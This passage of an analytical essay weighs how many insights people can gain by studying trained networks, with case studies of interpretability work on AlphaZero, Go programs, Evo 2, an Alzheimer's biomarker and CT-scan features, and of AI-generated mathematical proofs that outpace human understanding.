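However, we can't convert bits per second into insights per year. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate measures how quickly a person can settle uncertainty about the outcome of a given task, so typing a different letter counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. The sentence "If protein A is more than twice protein B, test for the disease" contains about 60 bits by the typist's measure, and a doctor can read it in a few seconds. The memory champion recalled 1,467 random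 digits, more than 20 times as many bits, without learning anything about the world. An insight's value doesn't depend on its length, and most of the time needed to understand it is spent on material the sentence leaves out.

The estimate casts doubt on brain-computer interfaces as a way to widen the bottleneck. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to connect brains to computers because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through such an interface, because they think the limit lies in thinking, which follows one strand at a time.

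### The burden of knowledge

How long an insight takes to learn also depends on what the learner already knows. Jones argued in earlier work that inventors face a growing "burden of knowledge", because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. He expected them to respond by starting their careers later, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams, and he found all three trends in US patent records.

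If he is right, *h* could fall even if people learn as fast as ever. For example, if the thousandth finding about blood proteins makes sense only to someone who knows 50 of the earlier ones, a newcomer has to learn 51 findings to understand it. Experts who have kept up need to learn only the latest finding, but there will be fewer of them, and each will know less about neighbouring fields.

*Against the Burden of Knowledge* objects that new theories often make old knowledge unnecessary. After Copernicus put the sun at the centre, improving the model meant replacing circular orbits with ellipses, which didn't require knowing Ptolemy's elaborate earth-centred astronomy. Kepler, who introduced the ellipses, had learned the old astronomy thoroughly, but later students could skip most of it.

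Microscope AI might leave people with less to learn if researchers found a compact theory inside a network that could replace many separate results. A list of a thousand protein ratios would give them more to learn. The learning burden therefore depends on whether networks contain short theories that people haven't thought of, and training a network only to predict doesn't require it to form them.

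### Many learners

The limit of 10 bits per second applies to a single brain. Different people can learn different things at the same time, so if the findings are independent, a field can increase *h* by hiring more researchers. In the backlog example, if each researcher absorbs one finding a year, 60 researchers fall far behind, but 1,000 keep up, and a rich country could afford that many.

It gets harder when people need to combine what they have learned. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and 100 people form 4,950. Liang builds this into a model of teams that work with AI agents. For a task of *E* decisions and a team of *n* people, the elapsed time is

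*T*(*n*) = *cE*/*n* + *βn* + *γnτ*

Here *c* is the human work per decision, *β* is the effort of keeping people consistent with one another, and *τ* is the factor by which agents multiply each person's output. Somebody must integrate all of that output, and *γ* sets how much effort this takes. Larger teams reduce the first term but increase the other two. The best team size is √(*cE*/(*β* + *γτ*)).

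In Liang's example of 5,000 decisions, the best team without agents has 100 people and finishes in 100 units of time. With agents that multiply output tenfold and cut the human work per decision to a tenth, the best team has 18 people and needs 55 units. The people do much less work, but the task still takes more than half as long. With the best team for each task, a task four times as large takes twice as long.

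Liang chose these values for illustration and was modelling people who direct agents, not people who study networks. But the same tension should arise wherever researchers have to integrate a lot of machine output into a shared understanding. Hiring more people also doesn't speed up a chain of insights in which each one must be understood before anyone can start on the next.

### One insight, many uses

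The best reply to the worry about speed is that people can reuse an insight. Suppose researchers spend 10,000 hours extracting the protein ratio and testing it. Laboratories then add a line to their printed reports that flags patients whose ratio is too high, which saves doctors five minutes in each of a million consultations a year, or about 83,000 hours in total. At that rate, the time saved matches the time spent on the research after roughly six weeks.

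Few of those doctors need to know how the researchers found the ratio. A small group understands it well enough to explain and defend it, and everybody else follows a rule, as most people do with vaccines. Most of the teaching therefore no longer delays use of the finding. The effort spent on understanding also stops growing with the number of uses, so even a very small *h* can produce large benefits if each insight is valuable enough.

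Reuse works only for knowledge that applies to many cases, but much of a deployed model's output is a separate answer to each question, as with AlphaFold's protein shapes. Rivals can also reuse insights. If the study-only party publishes the protein ratio, its competitors can add the same line to their reports the next day and keep using their models for everything else.

### AI tutors

A good AI tutor might raise *h* by adapting each lesson to what a person already knows. In the 100-week example, halving the teaching time from 12 weeks to 6 would lift the ceiling only from 5 times to about 7, because teaching and acting would still take 14 weeks.

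The evidence on whether AI helps people learn is mixed at best. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI assistance later understood the concepts less well and were worse at debugging, and they didn't save a significant amount of time. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because a tutor designed to teach might have different effects from an assistant that helps people finish a task. Heidari and Mohseni also accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help.

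Using the new model to teach its own discoveries would count as deployment, because learners rely on a tutor's answers. A strict study-only party would therefore have to use human teachers or ordinary software, while its rivals could give their researchers the best tutor available.

### Choosing what to learn

People can choose which findings to learn first. If a few are worth far more than the rest, a party that learns only those may lose little.

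Suppose the best of 1,000 findings is worth 1, the second best 1/2, the third best 1/3, and so on. The best 60 then hold about 63% of the total value. Doubling the number that people learn, to 120, would raise this to only 72%, so choosing well matters much more here than learning fast. If all the findings were worth the same, or if people had to choose at random, 60 of them would provide about 6% of the value.

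The best findings are hard to recognise before they are understood. Heidari and Mohseni suggest giving priority to findings whose failure would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, and to those on which many other findings depend. People can often judge this without understanding the findings themselves. Researchers can also measure how much a network relies on a feature before they know what the feature means, as Breiman did with the variables in his random forest. But a feature that matters to the network's predictions may be something doctors already know or can't change. The party could ask the model to rank the findings by their value to people, but it would then be relying on the model's judgement.

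The inequality that Chu and Evans found in citations measures where scientists' attention goes, but it doesn't show that they choose well either. Chu and Evans argue that overloaded scientists concentrate on familiar papers at the expense of good new ones.

### When a slow channel still wins

A party that studies and a rival that deploys may learn at different rates, for instance because the rival's best people are busy running its products. Let the study-only party gain *h*ₛ insights a year and the rival *h*ᵣ, each worth *v*. As before, the rival also gains *d* from deployment and expects to lose *c* through accidents and misuse. The study-only party comes out ahead if

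(*h*ₛ − *h*ᵣ)*v* > *d* − *c*

Suppose the study-only party learns 60 insights a year, each worth $2 million, while its rival learns none but uses ten million answers worth $3 each. If we ignore accidents, study yields $120 million a year and deployment yields $30 million, even though study produces only one insight for about every 167,000 answers the rival uses. The rival would need 40 million answers a year to catch up.

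If the rival also learns 50 insights, it gains $130 million and moves ahead. It doesn't have to find them itself if the study-only party publishes its results. If the two parties learn the same things, the left side of the inequality is zero and the outcome again depends only on *d* − *c*. A slow channel can therefore beat a fast one when its insights are valuable, reusable and hard for others to obtain, but it has no such advantage over a competitor that uses both channels.

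## What people have learned by looking inside models

Nobody seems to have counted how many insights people gain each year by studying trained networks, so the 60 in the last example was a guess. Published cases give some idea of the real number. A case counts fully towards *h* only if the finding came from inside a model, passed some test and was new to experts. Rediscoveries suggest that the method works, but people learn nothing new from them.

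### How sparse autoencoders work

Most recent cases use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that breaks another network's activations up into features. It describes the activations for each input as a sum of a few patterns:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*w*ₘ

Here *x* is the list of activations for one input, each *w* is a pattern that is the same for every input, and each *z* measures how strongly that pattern is present. There are usually more patterns than numbers in *x*, but for any one input almost every *z* must be zero. Training adjusts the patterns so that the few with a nonzero *z* rebuild *x* as closely as possible. In one medical system, a CT scan becomes 2,048 activations, which the autoencoder describes using 40 of its 8,192 patterns.

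Because the autoencoder can use only a few features for each input, it does best if each feature stands for something that recurs on its own. In the blood-test network, one feature might be active for patients with a high protein ratio and another for samples from a particular machine. The features come without names, so somebody has to look at the inputs on which each feature is most active and work out what they have in common.

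Many features may be useless. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers could find meaningful features in a model trained on microscope images of cells, where people have little idea what to expect, unlike with text or ordinary photographs. When they applied a standard sparse autoencoder, 7,640 of its 8,192 features were almost never active. Their own method reduced this number to 55. Some features matched cell types or the effects of switching off particular genes, while others picked out dead cells and light leaks.

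Biologists already knew most of these things, which is hard to avoid because the easiest way to check a feature is to compare it with something experts have already labelled. As a result, the features with the best evidence tend to be the least new.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess makes it easier to test whether people can learn something new from a network. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) showed that it had still learned many human chess concepts. The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's activations, and which can find only concepts that people already know how to label.

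Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked in AlphaZero for chess concepts that people didn't have. They searched its activations directly, rather than with a sparse autoencoder, for patterns that went with particular sequences of moves it favoured. They kept a pattern only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another AI system could learn to use it from examples. They then collected positions in which each pattern was prominent and turned them into puzzles.

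Four leading grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages without names, and the number of puzzles implies these counts:

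| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to weaken the king's defences by pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural square. In one line, that weakness later lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Provoking a pawn like this is an old idea, but Schut and colleagues thought combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice might be new. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

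The study is good evidence that very strong players can learn something from AlphaZero, but the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The later puzzles may have been easier, and there was no comparison group that practised on other positions. Players also failed to learn some concepts. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson, then missed the corresponding move in a new puzzle after it. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but decided against it, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more. The study tested players on puzzles rather than games, so it doesn't show that anyone became a stronger player.

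The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students often do, rather than from an explanation in words. Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters' exceptional ability to generalise from a few positions. The researchers could relate a new concept to known ones, such as controlling more space, but could not state it as a rule that an ordinary player could follow. A doctor would need unusual talent to learn about blood proteins this way.

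*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and also reported new strategic concepts. But showing that a player can use a concept is harder than labelling it as new.

### Go players learned from the moves

Players of the board game Go have learned a great deal from AI, but apparently very little from looking inside it. Daniel Filan made this point in a review of evhub's post on Olah's views. By then, free Go programs stronger than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had been available for a couple of years. Players had changed their minds about standard corner sequences after seeing which ones the programs chose, and they used the programs to review their own games, checking the estimated chance of winning after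 each move. But Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from the networks' internals, although some researchers had tried to visualise them.

Filan also noted that nobody seemed to know whether the programs understood the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of Go for which people have a satisfactory theory. This would be a convenient test, because researchers would know what to look for. Filan wasn't sure whether microscope AI had failed in Go or whether too few people had tried it.

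The observation still seems to hold, although two later studies come close to being exceptions. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used 10,000 human-annotated games to probe networks for established Go terms. This method can show where a network represents human knowledge but can't add to that knowledge.

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) aimed to teach people something new. They studied KataGo, a free program that has beaten top players. In each position, they picked ten stones, removed them in every possible combination and recorded how KataGo's estimate of White's chances changed. From this they calculated which groups of stones mattered together. Each position usually had 100 to 250 such groups, too many to teach, so they chose 50 combinations of stones with guidance from professional players.

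Many of the results agreed with what the professionals already thought, but a few puzzled them. In one position, a group of three stones counted in White's favour, while another group that shared two of those stones counted in Black's. The players couldn't explain why. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone played better after seeing the results. Even if players had improved, that would not have contradicted Filan, because the study used KataGo's estimates for altered boards, which are outputs of the model.

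In the comments on the same post, Olah guessed that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, had abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could understand them, but expected this to take more effort as the abstractions became more advanced. Go players have little reason to make that effort while the programs' moves are free and easy to copy.

### A genome model and what biologists already knew

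Evo 2 is a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, trained on the DNA of organisms ranging from bacteria to humans. It works like a language model, predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence. Since even experts can't read DNA fluently, biologists might learn more from looking inside Evo 2 than from looking inside a model trained on English.

*Interpreting Evo 2*, published in February 2025 by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the first results. Goodfire and Arc's scientists trained sparse autoencoders on Evo 2 and compared the features with standard genome annotations. They found features for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that code for protein and the parts that don't, and for common shapes within proteins. Another feature was active on prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome.

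The model developed these categories from strings of letters alone, which is impressive, but they are all in biology textbooks. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the paper later published in *Nature*, also lists familiar kinds of biological feature. The hope was that unfamiliar features would turn up too, and Goodfire described its work as *potentially* revealing new mechanisms.

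*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Evo 2's prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. The feature was active in the right places in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to the wrong regions. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79, so biologists looking for prophages would do better with existing software.

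### A possible signal for Alzheimer's disease

The case that most resembles the proposal for microscope AI began with a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. A company called Prima Mente trained a model named Pleiades on such fragments, including the chemical tags, known as methylation, that help control which genes are active. It then used the model to build a classifier for Alzheimer's, with blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

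Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines an Alzheimer's classifier. The researchers expected the classifier to depend mainly on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. Instead, a sparse autoencoder showed that nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with DNA fragment length. Cancer researchers were already studying fragment lengths, but according to Goodfire nobody had done so systematically for Alzheimer's.

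The researchers then turned the finding into a method that works without Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They used these in a simple logistic regression to classify 25 people from a separate study. Such tests are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing scores 0.5.

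| Information used | AUROC on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The combined classifier did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it isn't simply detecting any illness of the brain.

With so few people, however, the intervals are very wide, and those for fragment length and methylation overlap. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how laboratories collected the samples instead of the disease. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks). Goodfire is describing its own work, and "major" seems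 premature. Prima Mente is now running studies that follow people over time, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Prima Mente Unlocks Early Stage Alzheimer's Diagnostics with Epigenome Model*. Of the five stages from network to benefit, researchers have found and interpreted a signal and are still testing it.

### Glyph and 397 signs of future disease

Far larger numbers come from *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a project whose 22 authors are mostly at Stanford University. It used records from 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. For each patient, one model encoded the scan, a second the radiologist's report and a third the laboratory results. Sparse autoencoders trained on data from 11,009 of the patients, all from Stanford's main hospital, broke these encodings into 4,285 features.

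The researchers tested every feature against 141 diagnoses that patients might receive one to four years after the scan, for a total of 604,185 comparisons. Even if no feature were related to disease, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 30,000 false positives, so they used a far stricter one. They found 4,463 associations, involving 397 features, or 9% of all the features tested.

That 9% is the share of features that predicted some disease, not the share that people can interpret. Another AI system drafted the feature descriptions, and some descriptions had to combine several findings because the feature didn't seem to represent just one thing.

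Many associations also appeared in patients whose data had played no part in the search:

| Patients | Associations that reappeared |
|---|---|
| Other patients at the same Stanford hospital | 69.3% |
| Community hospital outside Stanford | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic, in other states | 54.7% |

The community hospital did better than Stanford partly because it had more patients, which makes real effects easier to detect. The Mayo figure covers only scans and reports because most patients there had no recent laboratory results.

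An association can appear in every dataset and still be uninformative. For example, patients with fluid in the abdomen often develop liver cancer because cirrhosis can cause both. When the researchers adjusted for age, smoking, other features and similar factors, only 26.8% of the associations remained at the original hospital and 20.7% at Mayo. The feature for abdominal fluid lost 54 of its 68 associations. The associations that remained are not necessarily causal.

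Most of the findings Holland and colleagues describe in detail were already known. Cirrhosis predicted liver cancer, poor kidney function predicted dialysis, and calcium in the arteries predicted heart disease. But they found that radiologists' reports didn't consistently mention nearly half of the important patterns in the scans. One such pattern predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. People who looked at the scans saw severely swollen loops of bowel filled with fluid. Earlier research had already linked blocked bowels to infection, but radiologists could now look for this sign.

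Another pattern, somewhere around the liver and bile ducts, predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 52 of those associations remained after adjustment. It often occurs in people who have had their gallbladder removed, but this does not explain its predictions. Holland and colleagues think the model may have learned to recognise something that doctors have never noticed, though nobody has identified it yet.

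People can use the findings about swollen bowels and DNA fragments without the original network, because radiologists can see the swelling for themselves and a laboratory can measure the fragments' length. To find out whether a patient has the unexplained liver pattern, however, a hospital has to run the scan through the network and trust the result. That is deployment, even though the score comes from inside the model and not from its usual output. A party using only microscope AI could investigate the pattern but couldn't use it to treat anyone until somebody learned to recognise it without the network.

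### How much the searches have yielded

Researchers rarely report how many hours studies like these took, and the number of named authors is only a crude guide to the labour involved.

| Case | Named authors | What they found | How they tested it | New to experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Schut and colleagues | 6, plus 4 grandmasters | At most 13 concepts | New puzzles: 25% correct before, 46% after | Partly |
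| Go, Zhou and colleagues | 6 | 50 combinations of stones | Professionals' opinions | A few, unexplained |
| Cell images, Donhauser and colleagues | 7 | Features for cell types and gene changes | Known labels and experts' opinions | Mostly no |
| Evo 2, Goodfire | 7 | Features for parts of genes, protein shapes and prophages | Known annotations; a later test on 80 genomes | No |
| Alzheimer's, Goodfire | Not given | One kind of signal | 25 people from another study | Yes, for this disease |
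| Medical records, Holland and colleagues | 22 | 397 predictive features | New patients at three sites | Mostly no; a few candidates |

These cases allow a very rough estimate of *h*. If we generously count all 13 chess concepts, the Alzheimer's signal and the two patterns from CT scans, people gained 16 insights between October 2023 and November 2026, or about five a year. Most were about chess, and none of the studies shows that an insight has changed how doctors treat patients. This is not a complete count, and a few other successes could easily double the figure. But even ten a year would be far fewer than the 60 in the earlier example, which was meant to represent a single field.

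The cases also suggest that explaining a pattern takes longer than finding it. Holland and colleagues could test more than 600,000 associations because computers did the work, and the same features were easy to extract at other hospitals. But one pattern in the liver remained unexplained after several rounds of targeted analysis. Faster search would produce more such patterns without explaining them.

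### What outputs could have taught instead

People might have learned some of this without looking inside a model. Schut and colleagues mention that human analysts, by studying AlphaZero's games, had already noticed its tendency to advance pawns at the edge of the board. In their experiment, they used the network's internals to choose the puzzles, but the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves and calculations, which are outputs. No comparison group studied AlphaZero positions chosen at random, so we don't know whether the choice of puzzles made a difference. The grandmasters' improvement is evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero, but much weaker evidence that they need to look inside the network to do it.

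So far, scientists have gained more from using Evo 2's outputs than from looking inside the model. Arc Institute's 2026 *Evo 2* anniversary article describes how scientists used the model in its first year. One team used its scores to estimate how variants of a gene affect the risk of Alzheimer's, and another used it to assess genetic variants in farm animals. Arc's own researchers had the model design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 (under 6%) reproduced and attacked the right bacteria. The team only had to grow the viruses to see which ones worked, and didn't need to understand why the others failed.

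Lindsey and colleagues also made discoveries from predictions. They scanned 80 bacterial genomes with many different models, and at least two models flagged each of 305 regions that the reference data did not list as prophages. They reviewed all 305 by hand and judged 22 likely to be real. The review took expertise, but they didn't need to know what the models had responded to.

Still, looking inside a model sometimes helps researchers decide what to test first. Fragment length was one of many possible signs of Alzheimer's that anyone could have tested, and researchers knew to start with it because they had looked inside Pleiades. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage". A correct diagnosis from the model would not have pointed them to fragment length.

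Glyph provides better evidence because Holland and colleagues compared it with alternatives. Associations based on its features reappeared at the community hospital 74.3% of the time, versus 63.9% for associations based on ordinary diagnosis codes, although the codes produced more associations overall. The researchers also had an AI agent search 342,647 medical papers, which yielded 411 published markers they could test on their own data. Across 21 diagnoses, these markers gave an average AUROC of 0.749 in new patients. Adding ten Glyph features for each diagnosis raised the average to 0.774. The gain was larger for some diseases, such as sepsis, but negligible for dementia. So the models' internals contained a modest amount of useful information that the published markers lacked.

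A party that strictly limits itself to studying models has to give up whatever people learn from their answers, which now include proofs of new theorems. In Go, nearly everything people have learned from models has come from the models' answers.

### Failed searches and scarce skills

Published cases probably make examining models look more productive than it is. If ten teams each spend a year examining a model and only one finds anything worth publishing, the literature will show one insight for one year of work, when the teams spent ten years in total. Nobody knows the true ratio of insights to work, since researchers have little reason to write up a network they learned nothing from. Filan's uncertainty about Go is an example of the problem, because a lack of results looks the same whether people failed or never tried.

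Researchers also select results within projects. Goodfire trained autoencoders on several layers of Evo 2, then concentrated on the one whose features looked most interesting. That is a sensible way to explore, but the examples in the announcement were therefore not typical, and the prophage feature proved less reliable when Lindsey and colleagues tried it on a wider range of genomes. Large effects also tend to shrink when retested. In Glyph, a moderate increase in the feature for cirrhosis multiplied the odds of later liver cancer by 2.45 at the hospital where the researchers found the association, but by only 1.64 at Mayo. Differences between the patients could explain some of that drop, but researchers who choose the strongest results from a large search will also choose some that were strong by luck.

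There is also a bias in the other direction, because sparse autoencoders are recent, few people have used them on scientific models, and most of the cases here date from 2025 or 2026. The rate of five insights a year may reflect how little people have searched more than how much there is to find.

More effort would require more people who can do the work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the necessary mix of skills as rare. The work requires knowing how to analyze a network's internals and knowing enough about livers or chess openings to tell a discovery from a mistake or something already known. The cases fit this view. Schut and colleagues needed some of the best chess players in the world, and Goodfire needed Arc's biologists. Tom McGrath led the first AlphaZero study, was also an author of the second, and then worked on Evo 2 at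 Goodfire. Since one person worked on three of the best-known cases, a laboratory that wants to increase *h* may find it harder to hire researchers than to buy computers.

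## Results that are verified but not yet understood

In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems faster than mathematicians could study the solutions. This shows how people absorb discoveries, on a much larger scale than the few findings from inside models do. It doesn't test interpretability, because nobody had to examine weights or activations to get the proofs. But people need time to understand a discovery however it came out of the model. If anything, a proof should take less time to understand than a structure found inside a network, because a proof is already an argument that people can try to read, whereas researchers who find a structure have to work out the argument themselves.

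### A counterexample explained within a day

On 20 July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Claude Fable. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. Polynomial maps use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another. To test whether a map can be reversed near every point, mathematicians use its rates of change to calculate the Jacobian determinant, which has to be a constant other than zero.

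The counterexample takes three numbers and returns these three:

- (1 + *z*₁*z*₂)³*z*₃ + *z*₂²(1 + *z*₁*z*₂)(4 + 3*z*₁*z*₂)
- *z*₂ + 3*z*₁(1 + *z*₁*z*₂)²*z*₃ + 3*z*₁*z*₂²(4 + 3*z*₁*z*₂)
- 2*z*₁ − 3*z*₁²*z*₂ − *z*₁³*z*₃

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map isn't reversible because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient reader can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that computer checks in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement. They finished their own check in Isabelle, a similar program, by 21 July.

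None of these checks explains why such a map exists. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, addressed that question in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, posted on his blog What's new on 21 July 2026. The formula looked to him at first like a "massive miracle" because about 1,300 possible nonconstant terms in the determinant all had to vanish, while a map of this degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust.

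Tao's explanation starts from ordinary multiplication. The cubic polynomial (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, since any of the three factors can be the linear one. The cubic alone therefore doesn't determine which pair produced it. Knowing roughly what the pair was is enough to recover it exactly, provided that the two polynomials share no root and their scale is fixed, because small changes don't mix up the roots. So multiplication is reversible near each such pair but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs.

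The remaining difficulty is that each pair has five coefficients, while the counterexample has only three free numbers. Tao imposes two conditions on the pairs and shows by calculation that polynomials in three free numbers can describe all the remaining pairs. The second condition can be one of three types, and only one type works. Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this, but the calculation leads to Alpöge's map, apart from a trivial change of variables.

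A mathematician interviewed by Fortune (2026) described understanding something as making it fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. By that standard, Tao understood nearly all of the counterexample a day after its announcement. He had help from geometric explanations others had already found and from an AI chatbot, which he used to discuss the problem and confirm calculations.

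The explanation may have spread more slowly than that. *Jacobian Conjecture*, a later paper by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, gives simple conditions that explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but calls the map's coefficients an open problem. It doesn't mention Tao's derivation, which produces the coefficients, and it treats the two-variable version of the conjecture as settled when that version is still open. The paper is therefore poor evidence that experts can't explain the coefficients, though it does suggest that one person's understanding doesn't immediately reach everyone else who is interested.

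### Thirty days of work on the Komlós conjecture

The Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines, but people have also absorbed a much more technical result quickly. Suppose researchers want to split patients into two groups for a trial. Each patient has a list of measurements, scaled so that the squares of that patient's measurements add up to at most 1. The Komlós conjecture, which dates from the early 1980s, implies that the researchers can always choose the groups so that the two groups' totals for each measurement differ by at most a fixed number *C*, however many patients and measurements there are.

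An AI system run by Guo, Fang and Lu found the first proof, with a *C* of about 7.5. The proof used a lot of advanced machinery. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) describes the next thirty days. Two researchers used AI to reduce *C* to about 6.9. Another mathematician removed much of the machinery, and Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof that needed none of it. Guo, Fang and Lu's system also produced an efficient method for choosing the groups, and somebody else then made it faster. Kintali showed that no fixed *C* is enough if the groups must also stay balanced after each patient joins.

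Hollom then rewrote the elementary proof for other mathematicians, going through it three times in increasing detail. This version gives a *C* of about 31, more than four times the original figure. As in Breiman's hepatitis example, the version that is easier to follow is less precise.

AI did some of the simplifying and extending, so the thirty days don't measure unaided human speed. The people involved also had little catching up to do, because Lovett had worked on this family of problems for years and the AI system had built on recent ideas by two other mathematicians. A result from an area with few experts, or one based on unfamiliar ideas, might take much longer.

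### Proofs that people can't yet explain

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 families of problems. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as a claim about satisfying many constraints at once. Even if some solution meets 99% of the constraints, finding one that meets 1% can be NP-hard, so experts don't expect any fast method to exist.

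The proof came with a version that Lean had checked. But Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that nobody yet appeared to understand this proof or almost any of the others. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working towards a proof, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Many citations were irrelevant, and the paper used earlier work without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component was supposed to do, and it combined claims from all over the paper to answer. She thought a more natural proof might exist.

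These were one expert's first impressions. A few days later, Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, published a guide to 38 of the 372 families, including this one. An AI system read each family, picked out up to three new ideas and searched for earlier versions of them. For the Unique Games proof, the main new idea was an unusual way of encoding information, together with a test that adds random errors, designed so that an existing theorem could complete the proof. That gives specialists a place to start, but Xie doesn't present it as an explanation of the whole proof, and no expert seems to have published one since.

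Xie also explains why the release is hard to read. Some manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long, and finding the central idea can mean tracing many parameters through many sections. The release is so large that ten groups working in parallel, each taking a month per family as with Komlós, would need about three years to get through it, and each group would need the right experts.

Part of the difficulty may come from how AI systems construct proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by what each proof cites. The citations in separate AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to those in human proofs, and changing the instructions didn't remove the difference. AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs. These results don't show that people find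 the AI proofs harder to follow.

On 20 November, before anyone could have finished studying October's result, Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a known estimate. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take more than two years to read at one line per second, 40 hours a week. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson predicts that mathematicians will probably take years to explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, another famous conjecture and an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as Aaronson recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

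### From a proof to a textbook

Tao had expected a backlog like this. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, argues that solving a problem involves several goals that people rarely had to separate. He arrives at five stages:

1. Generation: somebody, or some system, produces a proof.
2. Verification: people or programs check that it is correct.
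3. Exposition: an author explains it clearly.
4. Acceptance: other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work.
5. Canonicalization: the field finds the right general statement and the right proof, and puts them in its textbooks.

When proofs were scarce, progress on one goal usually meant progress on the others. Whoever solved a hard problem typically developed a technique, taught it to students and could explain it to colleagues. An AI system can produce a correct proof without any of this happening. Tao expects results to pile up before each of the later stages, a condition he calls "proof indigestion".

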